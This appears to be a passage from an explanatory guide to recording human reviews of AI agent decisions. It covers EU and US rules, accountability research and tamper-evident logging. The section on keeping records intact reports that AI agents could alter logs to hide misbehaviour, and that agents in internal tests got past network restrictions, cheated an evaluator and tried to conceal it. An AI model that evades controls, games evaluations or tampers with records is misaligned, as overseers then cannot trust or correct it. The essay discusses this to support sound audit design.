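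The EU has postponed these duties. According to the copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

### Two unfinished standards

Because Article 12 leaves so much open, technical standards will probably shape what providers log. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on logging for AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the final draft, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model, which describes the data in log entries and how it fits together. Organisations are meant to use the standard alongside a risk management system.

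The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European text connects it to the AI Act. A provider that follows a European standard of this kind can be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18229-1, covers how to choose which events to log, how to reassess that choice over time, and how to store and protect the logs. It has separate clauses on events that may point to hazards, on substantial modifications to a system, and on what deployers need for monitoring. Clause 5.6.5 concerns natural persons involved in review, but it belongs to the part on remote biometric identification, the same narrow field as Article 12(3)(d). The draft is also aimed mainly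 at organisations that put AI systems on the market, only some of which employ the reviewers.

Neither standard appears to be in force yet. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. The May draft of prEN 18229-1 carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for ISO/IEC 24970 from the German standards body DIN, still lists a final draft and no published edition. A final draft normally needs only one more vote, so the international standard may be close to publication.

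### Colorado's presumption

The record of a human review may help determine whether Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing, lending and health care. Rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make it harder for an employer to argue that the law does not apply because the software only ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the decision.

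Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, if a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the law presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided

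- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary for that review;
- had the authority to carry it out; and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision contradicted the tool's output also counts.

In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer has no rebuttal if a manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

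Much of this evidence would come from fields in the refund record. The saved screen shows what other information the reviewer had, the times give some idea of whether they could have read it, and the authority field shows whether they were free to disagree. To cover expertise, the record would need an addition, such as a link to the reviewer's training record. But most of these fields show only that the reviewer could have thought independently, not that they did. A recruiter, for example, could open every document, wait five minutes and then copy the AI's ranking.

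An earlier version of the rules included stronger evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards for comment. Under one, an output would count unless its effect was trivial. The employer could rebut that presumption by showing that the decider had never seen the output, had recorded an independent judgment before it became available, or had applied a fixed criterion such as a minimum grade average. Under the other, more lenient standard, an output might not count if independent information had played a significantly larger role. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, combines evidence listed under both standards and adds sufficient time, which neither included.

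A judgment recorded before the AI's output appears is better evidence than a long viewing time, because the output cannot have influenced it. To use this evidence, an employer has to record both when the output first appeared on the reviewer's screen and when the reviewer decided.

According to the August notice, the law does not count tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review as automated decision-making technology. But the summary in the oven case may have caused the mistake by omitting the replacement, so companies have good reason to save such summaries even where the law does not cover them.

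The presumption affects only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law covers the tool, the employer has to explain its decision to rejected applicants. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required an explanation within 30 days that set out the roles of the tool and any human reviewers, the tool's version number if it had one, and the main reasons for the decision. A reference to "internal standards" would not be specific enough. Staney reports the same deadline in the adopted rules. An employer that never recorded the version or the recruiter's part in the decision would struggle to write this explanation accurately.

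Businesses and advocates wanted opposite changes to the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption that kept to the wording of the statute, and complained that the department had not estimated the cost of compliance. The researcher Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, called for records of what human reviewers had actually considered, so that people could find grounds to challenge a decision.

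It may be some time before anyone learns how much evidence is enough. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final as of 3 December. A court order also suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, have a higher threshold. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that wants to stay outside California's rules would therefore need much the same records as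 one that wants to rebut Colorado's presumption.

### Drug records and a proposed format for agents

Drug regulators have required detailed electronic records for much longer. The US rule 21 CFR 11.10(e) requires companies to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company has to keep the trail at least as long as the record. Section 11.50 requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. An approval screen could usefully record this meaning too, because clicking "OK" might mean "I checked this" or only "I have seen this".

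The current version of Annex 11, the European equivalent, dates from 2011. It requires companies to document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data, and to be able to convert audit trails into a generally intelligible form. Companies decide whether to build in an audit trail based on a risk assessment. A stricter draft revision, which European regulators published for comment in 2025, would require systems to automatically log who changed what and when, with the old and new values, and to prompt users for a reason when they change existing data.

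These rules fit reversals well, because a reversal changes an earlier entry, but they fit first decisions less well. An audit trail like a drug company's might show that reviewer 14 changed a refund from "held" to "approved" at 10:43, and why, without showing that the summary on the screen was incomplete. In a laboratory, the underlying measurements usually remain on file for an inspector, but an agent may write a summary for one reviewer and never produce the same text again.

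*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format specifically for AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed. Its account of the law is also unreliable. It wrongly gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

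Each record in the format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and a hash that links it to the previous record so that later tampering is detectable. Another mandatory field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Before an agent in a high-risk system moves money, the software must record the authorisation, and it must then add another record with the result. A refusal recorded only afterwards would not prove that anything had stopped the agent.

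The format gives much less space to reviewers. The field for human involvement, "human_override", is optional and holds a pseudonym or role, a reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. This works when a reviewer refuses a refund, but the oven refund went wrong because the reviewer agreed with the agent. An organisation that filled in the field only for overrides would document them better than the approvals it most needed to examine.

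Another weakness is that "success" has two meanings. Before an action, it means someone or something authorised the agent to proceed, and afterwards it means the agent completed the action. A colleague who missed the timing field could mistake an approval for a payment, so the refund record lists the decision and its effect separately.

### Recording too little or too much

To protect privacy, Sharif's format bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record and stores only their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can show that a saved summary is the one the reviewer saw, but nobody can recover the summary from it. If the company deletes the original, a colleague who checks the case later will know that the reviewer saw something, but not what it was. Sharif allows organisations to keep the raw material in a separate, restricted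 system and link it to the record. For review decisions, they need to keep that copy for as long as somebody may need to check the case.

The opposite mistake is to save everything in one place. Reading time is a more serious limit than storage, which is rarely a problem. Sharif recommends a limit of 64 kilobytes per record, and at that size the company's 10,000 monthly decisions would take up only about 640 megabytes. But suppose a colleague re-reviews 200 decisions a month. At three minutes each, the work takes 10 hours. If every record contains the agent's complete log and the customer's whole history, and takes 20 minutes to read, the work takes about 67 hours. The colleague would probably start to skim, and could miss the one line about a replacement oven just as the reviewer did.

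Collecting more data also reduces the privacy of the people it describes. Customers' photographs and messages may contain private details, and software that records every mouse movement would put reviewers under constant surveillance. Reviewers who know the company measures their viewing time may also leave cases open longer without reading them more carefully, which would make the measurement useless.

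A reasonable compromise is a short record, like the one for the oven refund, with links to the saved screen, the photographs and the agent's log. Most readers would need only the short record, and an investigator could open the links. The amount of detail could also depend on the stakes. The record of a 20-dollar refund may need little more than the reviewer, the decision and the versions of the agent and the policy, while the release of a new version of the agent may justify keeping the full test results.

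There seems to be little research on which fields later readers use, so the company would have to find out for itself. Every few months, it could give a colleague ten old records and ask them to reconstruct each decision without speaking to the reviewer. If the colleague repeatedly needs a fact that the records lack, the company should add a field for it. A field that nobody consults in several rounds may be safe to drop, although some fields, such as the agent's version number, matter only when something has gone wrong.

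## Asking reviewers to give reasons

The reviewer who approved the oven refund recorded the reason as "Photos show a broken door". This was true and probably took five seconds to type. But the refund was wrong because the company had already sent a replacement, which the reason didn't address.

A company may ask reviewers for reasons because it hopes they will think harder if they have to explain themselves. It may also want a record that a colleague can check later. The evidence that giving reasons makes reviewers think harder is mixed, and the effect depends heavily on when the company asks and who will read the answer.

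### Forms a reason can take

| Form | What the reviewer might have entered for the oven refund |
|---|---|
| Reason code | "Damaged on arrival", chosen from a menu |
| Short free text | "Photos show a broken door" |
| Checklist | Damage visible: yes. Order matches: yes. Replacement already sent: not checked |
| Cited rule and evidence | "Refund policy 7 allows a refund or a replacement, not both. Delivery page shows …" |

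Reason codes are quick to enter and easy to count. If refusals coded "wrong amount" double in a week, something has probably changed in the agent. But codes force every case into a category chosen in advance, and a busy reviewer may settle on one that is always accepted. Free text can capture reasons nobody anticipated, but somebody has to read it. Unlike codes or free text, a checklist reminds the reviewer of steps they might have skipped, but people can tick boxes without doing the checks.

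A reason that cites a rule and evidence takes the longest to write and is the easiest to verify. In the oven case, a strong reason would have been: "Refuse. Refund policy 7 allows a refund or a replacement, not both. The photos show a broken door, but the delivery page shows a working replacement delivered on 26 February." A reviewer could not have written this without opening the delivery page. An equally specific reason for approving the refund would have had to state that no replacement had been sent, and in checking that, the reviewer would have discovered that one had.

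If a reason like this takes 45 seconds, writing one for each of the 10,000 monthly decisions would take 125 hours, nearly a fifth of the four reviewers' working time. It makes more sense to use codes for small refunds and ask for the rule and the evidence for large ones.

### When expecting to explain helps

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. This is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how they reached their judgment, and entitled to ask. People who know the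 audience's views tend to conform to them. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said, which psychologists call *defensive bolstering*.

More effort also helps only with mistakes caused by too little effort. A reviewer who does not know that replacements appear on a separate page will not look there, however carefully they think about the photographs.

An earlier experiment shows all three reactions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position,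 and half afterwards. Trained coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who saw several sides of an issue and related them to each other.

| Audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who wrote them down before taking a position and did not know their audience's views. Among people who took a position first, accountability made thinking simpler, even though all of the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves.

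Conformity appeared only among people who wrote first. On a seven-point scale of how liberal their positions were, those with no audience averaged 4.80, those expecting to face a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. Asking for reasons early may therefore backfire if reviewers know what the reader wants. For example, reviewers whose manager often complains about the cost of refunds will probably write many well-argued refusals.

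The experiment measured how people thought about questions with no agreed answer, so it cannot show whether complex thinking makes a refund decision more accurate. It also involved a single session with a stranger, whereas reviewers soon learn what their managers like. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that accountability can change what intelligence analysts say they think as well as how they think. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

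Evidence from professionals is more encouraging in one respect. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt organisation, half of them suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it. In the first two, with 86 students and 77 regulators, the instructions told some participants that somebody would assess their judgments. This made no difference, apparently because many of them overlooked it. The third involved 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. Those participants remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual mistakes than the others, but they were no more likely to weigh the evidence in a connected argument. A line in the refund policy saying that "decisions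 may be reviewed" would probably make no difference either, because reviewers could overlook it as participants did in the first two experiments.

The closest evidence on people working with automation comes from flight simulations. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or recommended the wrong action. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss those problems or follow the bad recommendations. This suggests accountability can reduce overreliance on a machine, at least for students in a short session.

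Asking reviewers to give reasons may do less in an established workplace. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covered 3,266 managers at one company, who rated 17,149 employees. The accountability measure did not detectably narrow the gaps between the ratings of white and minority employees. Similar wording did change decisions in an online experiment with hypothetical cases, and the researchers found no sign that the managers had ignored the message. The result concerns racial gaps and may not apply to other errors. Still, the study is the largest of these tests and the only one in which people made real decisions in their own jobs, so a company should not count on the effects psychologists find in laboratories.

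### Asking before or after the decision

The 1989 results support asking for reasons early. With an AI system, the best time may be before the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation, as in the method Mitchell and colleagues discuss. The refund screen could first show the owner's message, the photographs and the order. The reviewer would enter a provisional answer with one reason before seeing the agent's summary and recommendation. The record would keep both the provisional and the final answer, so a colleague could see whether the agent had changed the reviewer's mind.

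Reviewers who expect somebody to read their provisional answer may feel committed to it and defend it even when the agent is right. In the 1989 experiment, people who took a position anonymously did not think more simply afterwards, which suggests that the problem comes from having to answer for the position. A company could reduce the pressure by promising never to count a change of mind against reviewers, although I know of no test of such a promise.

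The procedure also takes extra time and does not suit every decision. A reviewer can form a view on a refund without the agent's help, but cannot sensibly say, before looking at the agent's version, how they would rewrite 300 lines of software.

Most systems would presumably ask for reasons at the moment of decision, because a text box beside the "approve" button is easy to add. By then, many reviewers will have made up their minds. Asking only after somebody has found a problem saves the most time but gives the least reliable answers, because the reviewer has handled thousands of cases since and now knows how this one turned out.

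Few recent studies of AI advice isolate the effect of giving reasons. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which people predicted diabetes with help from an AI. After receiving explanations of the AI's output together with guided reflection, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong and predicted more accurately. Guided reflection resembles a request for reasons, but the explanations may account for some of the improvement.

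### Judging the process or the result

Once reviewers have given reasons, the company has to decide whether to hold them accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or only for whether it turned out right (*outcome accountability*). The catering company would ask whether the reviewer checked the delivery page under process accountability, and whether the refund was correct under outcome accountability.

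Early research favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it with outcome accountability in 1996, in experiments where people judged other people's attitudes. Participants who had to justify their procedure judged their own accuracy more realistically, but they also used more irrelevant information. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found in three studies that the advantage depends on the task. Process accountability improved judgments when each piece of information simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but gave no advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on another. The oven refund is partly of this second kind, because a broken door supports a refund only if the customer has not had a replacement. However, the company's written rule makes that connection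 explicit, whereas the participants had to work out such connections from examples.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that having to explain judgments did not make them more accurate. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from interacting features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for somebody else to reproduce them. In the test that followed, their average error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who had explained nothing, and the statistical analysis favoured there being no effect. In a second experiment, 110 people judged bugs whose features simply added up, and the average errors were 6.2 for those who explained and 5.8 for those who did not. The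 only effect of explaining a judgment was that people felt less confident about it.

These participants knew from the start that they would have to explain some of their judgments, but not which ones, and their explanations only had to let someone else reproduce the judgment. Reviewers are in a similar position when their software prompts them for a reason after randomly chosen decisions. The study is weaker evidence about reviewers who expect an informed colleague to question whether they were right.

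*How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking experiment with managers choosing projects to fund. Process accountability led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes, despite a concern that it might draw managers into unimportant details.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), the largest comparison, supports the opposite conclusion. It randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process, outcome or hybrid accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test, and could update them as the news changed. The outcome group was scored only on accuracy. Half of the process group's score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and citing sources, and the other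 half from how useful other trained forecasters found the written explanations. The hybrid group's score weighted accuracy and process equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gave an event a 75 percent chance would score 0.125 if it occurred. The combined forecasts of the outcome group averaged 0.277, the hybrid group's 0.297 and the process group's 0.330. People with no accountability scored 0.411, but they were not a randomly assigned comparison group, so their result is weaker evidence.

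The process group's written explanations helped other forecasters improve their predictions more than the outcome group's did. An organisation may therefore benefit from written reasons even if writing them doesn't improve the writers' own decisions.

A company that reviews AI agents can seldom judge its reviewers by outcomes, as the outcome group was judged. Forecasters received a score whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. The catering company learned of the oven mistake only by chance, and in most cases it never learns the outcome. If it judged reviewers by the errors that came to light, it would mainly measure bad luck. Random re-review would give it a fairer measure of accuracy, but a sample of 200 decisions a month would include only about 50 from each of the four reviewers. Until enough results accumulate, the company has little choice but to ask whether reviewers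 made the right checks.

### Reasons only for disagreement

Many systems ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI, which makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Suppose a reviewer checks refunds that the AI has approved. The reviewer considers a wrong approval and a wrong refusal equally bad, and so refuses any refund that is more likely to be wrong than right. If writing up a refusal feels a tenth as bad as making a mistake, the reviewer will refuse only when the chance that the refund is wrong exceeds 55 percent. In general, if the write-up feels *k* times as bad as a mistake, the threshold for refusing rises from 1/2 to (1 + *k*)/2, even though the reviewer's ability to spot bad refunds has not changed.

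*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. Requiring reasons only for overrides adds to this tendency.

Kentucky introduced a similar rule in 2011, when a new law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. If the score was low or moderate, the default was release without a cash payment, and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, which could be very short. Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that the law changed how judges set bail at first, but it raised the number of people released only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, so having to give a reason evidently did little to stop them from departing from the default.

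Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also on Kentucky, found that the recommendations themselves still influenced judges' decisions. Albright compared cases in which judges received a lenient recommendation with similar cases in which they did not, and estimated that the recommendation made lenient decisions about 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gives judges reputational cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official recommendation was to release. The refund reviewer has the same protection, since they can say that the agent proposed the payment.

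The two findings are compatible because a recommendation can sway judges in borderline cases even if they still ignore it in many others. Neither study isolates the effect of requiring a reason, since that requirement was introduced at the same time as the compulsory score and the new default. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions.

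People who constantly have to give reasons may stop giving accurate ones. In hospitals, prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and often asks for a reason if they proceed. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Sarah Slight and colleagues (2013) later compared doctors' reasons for overriding alerts with patients' records. In 121 overrides that they considered appropriate, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed such monitoring in only 43. Some doctors may have monitored patients without recording it, but for many, "will monitor" had probably become the quickest way to dismiss the warning.

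Defenders of the one-sided rule can reply that overrides are rarer than approvals and more likely to be wrong, so they need more explanation. Overrides are not rare in these hospitals or courts, but they may well be for a reliable agent. Suppose 300 of the catering agent's 10,000 proposals are bad, and reviewers refuse 200 of the bad ones and 200 good ones. Half of the refusals are then mistakes, compared with about 1 percent of the approvals (100 of 9,600). A colleague will find far more errors per hour by reading the reasons for refusals than by reading reasons for approvals.

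But wrong approvals, though rarer, may cost more. If each wrong approval loses 4,200 dollars and each wrong refusal costs 300 dollars in delay and lost business, the 100 wrong approvals cost 420,000 dollars and the 200 wrong refusals cost 60,000. The reply therefore justifies asking for a reason for every override, but not accepting large approvals without one. The company could require reasons for all refusals, all approvals above 1,000 dollars and a random sample of smaller approvals, provided reviewers see the request for a reason when they open the case, not after they decide it.

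It would also help to ask reviewers what kind of disagreement led them to override the agent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges sometimes know things a risk score omits, such as an expression of remorse, but can also be swayed by irrelevant things such as tiredness. A reviewer could indicate whether they had a fact the agent lacked, thought the agent had misread a fact, or disagreed with how it applied the policy. The first two answers are easy to check, and the company could use them to decide whether to fix the agent's data or how the agent reads it.

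### Real grounds and later rationalisations

Even an honest reason may not describe what led to the decision. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, gave participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

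Professional reviewers have rules and evidence to rely on, so their reasons should be more reliable than a stranger's explanation of why they find a face attractive. They may still overstate how much information they considered. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) argues that people form opinions faster than they expect and are generally unaware of their mental processes. A reviewer may sincerely believe that they weighed a customer's whole history when they actually decided after seeing the first photograph.

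Writing the reason before the decision does not entirely solve this problem. On a view associated with the psychologist Leon Festinger, people adjust their assessment of the evidence to fit a choice only after committing to it. Simon (2004) contrasts this with the view that the adjustment is part of reaching the decision. Experiments that Simon published with Keith Holyoak in 1999 support the second view. Participants acted as the judge in a dispute between a company and an investor. As they began to favour one side, they came to find its arguments stronger, even before they gave a verdict. A reviewer who writes a reason just before recording a decision may therefore already have adjusted their assessment of the evidence to fit it.

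Written reasons are poor evidence of what went on in a reviewer's mind but much better evidence about the case, because a colleague can check them against it. If a reviewer writes "The customer already had a working replacement", a colleague can find out whether that is true without knowing what prompted the reviewer to look. If 30 refusals in a month mention deliveries that the agent's summaries left out, the company has found a fault in the agent. Reasons also give an affected person something to dispute, which is one purpose of the EU's requirement that online platforms explain their decisions to users.

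These benefits disappear if the software writes the reason, so the box for it should start empty. A reviewer who accepts a paragraph drafted by the agent adds no new information to the record, and the fluent text may make it look as though somebody checked the case.

### The duty to inquire in UK law

For public officials in the UK, a well-written reason is not enough if they failed to find out the facts. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). After a local election, the new council in Tameside dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish the area's grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan, saying the change was unreasonable. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said a court must ask whether the minister asked himself the right question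 and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

The duty to inquire is modest. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court stressed that public bodies normally decide for themselves how much to inquire. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

The duty would require an official who relies on AI advice to understand what information the system had used and to follow up obvious gaps, but not to repeat the system's work. Suppose a benefits officer refuses a claim based on an AI summary of 60 pages of medical evidence. If the summary is usually accurate and contains nothing odd, reading it with the key documents may well be reasonable. But if the office knows that the software tends to leave out letters from specialists, the officer would find it much harder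 to justify not looking for them.

Courts have already dealt with human summaries that left things out. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal held that the law does not treat a minister as knowing whatever civil servants know. If a briefing omits something the minister was legally required to consider, the decision may be unlawful even if the department had the information. By analogy, an official could not claim to have considered a document merely because the AI had processed it.

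*Bridges* (2020), a case about facial recognition, came closer to AI advice but concerned a different duty. Equality law required South Wales Police to check whether its software was biased by race or sex, and the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough. The manufacturer had kept the details of the training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

The *Tameside* duty concerns what an official finds out, not what they write down, but a record made at the time is the natural way to prove they met it, and later explanations carry less weight. In *Ermakov* (1996), a London council gave a homeless man one reason for refusing to house him, but when the man challenged the decision, an officer gave the court a different reason. The Court of Appeal held that such evidence can clarify the original reasons but should not normally replace them. An official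 who wrote only "agree with AI recommendation" may have little to rely on in court, even if they had read all 60 pages.

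## Keeping the record intact and open to inspection

A record made at the time is better evidence than a later explanation only if nobody has quietly changed it since. Once the oven refund turned out to be wrong, the reviewer had a motive to reopen the March entry and add "checked deliveries, found nothing", and their manager might have wanted the entry deleted.

### How records fail

A reviewer or manager can edit an entry through the ordinary screen if the software lets them. An administrator who runs the database can delete the entry, along with the log lines that record the deletion. A backup may still hold the original, but only someone who thinks to compare it with the current database will notice the change.

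An AI agent can also alter records if it has permission to write to them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, Rein (2026) observes that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and the models' written reasoning, but Rein advises against relying on this. Organisations should treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the software that records and displays it as they would any security-critical system. The display matters because an accurate log is little help to a reviewer if the screen omits much of it.

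Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Sometimes nobody makes an entry, for example because a manager approves a refund by phone or runs an agent with the approval step switched off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses an episode from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. If nothing recorded what such agents did, no later technique can recover it. In other cases the entry survives but its supporting material is lost, for example because the record links to photographs on a server that the company has since closed.

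Records can also be lost before anyone knows they matter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An organisation that deleted such records after a month would have had much less to audit.

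### Corrections as new entries

The simplest protection is *append-only* storage, in which people can add entries but cannot change or remove them. A correction is then a new entry, like the reversal of the oven refund. Nobody could edit the original approval to add a link to its reversal, so the software would have to find the reversal and show it whenever somebody opened the original.

Software usually enforces append-only storage, and an administrator with full control of the machine can get around it. Someone outside the administrator's control therefore needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered the log.

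### Hash chains

A *hash chain* helps keep the record intact. The software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on all earlier entries.

A toy version that is easy to check by hand calculates each entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

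| Entry | Original refund | Original code | Altered refund | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,200 | 4,200 → 200 | $420 | 420 → 420 |
| 2 | $185 | 7 × 200 + 185 = 1,585 → 585 | $185 | 7 × 420 + 185 = 3,125 → 125 |
| 3 | $60 | 7 × 585 + 60 = 4,155 → 155 | $60 | 7 × 125 + 60 = 935 → 935 |

Suppose a manager changes the first refund from 4,200 to 420 dollars to make the mistake look smaller. If the manager leaves the stored codes alone, anyone who recalculates the first code will get 420, but the log will show 200. If the manager replaces all three codes, the log will be consistent again, but its last code will be 935, and anyone who noted the original 155 will know that somebody rewrote the log.

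The method therefore depends on keeping the latest code somewhere the manager cannot reach. The catering company could email it to an outside accountant every evening. If the manager deleted the last few entries, the shorter chain would still be valid, but it would no longer match the emailed code. The manager could still rewrite any entries made since the last email.

The toy rule is also easy to cheat, because a refund of 5,200 dollars would produce the same first code as one of 4,200. Real systems often use SHA-256, a function that calculates a 32-byte code from the complete text. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same code.

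In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a way to protect logs on a machine that an intruder might eventually take over. The machine starts with a secret key that a trusted computer also holds. It seals each entry with the current key, calculates the next key from it with a one-way function, and then destroys the current key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday can write anything in the log from then on, but cannot work backwards from Friday's key to Thursday's, and so cannot forge Thursday's entries without the trusted computer detecting it.

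### Merkle trees

An auditor has to work through every later entry to check one old entry against the end of a chain. A *Merkle tree* shortens this check by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries A, B, C and D, the software hashes each one, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. It then combines these two into a single hash at the top, called the *root*.

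Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to confirm that C is in the log. The company supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and combines that with the combined hash of A and B. If the final hash matches the root, C is in the log exactly as the auditor received it.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

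In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) used a tree of this kind to design a log whose auditors do not trust the person or machine keeping it. The keeper has to prove that particular entries are still present and that today's log is consistent with the one the auditors saw earlier. Crosby and Wallach reported that their version could add more than 1,750 entries a second. At that speed, the catering company's 10,000 monthly decisions would take about six seconds. The log protects events recorded before the keeper turned dishonest, and auditors have to keep issuing challenges for the protection to work.

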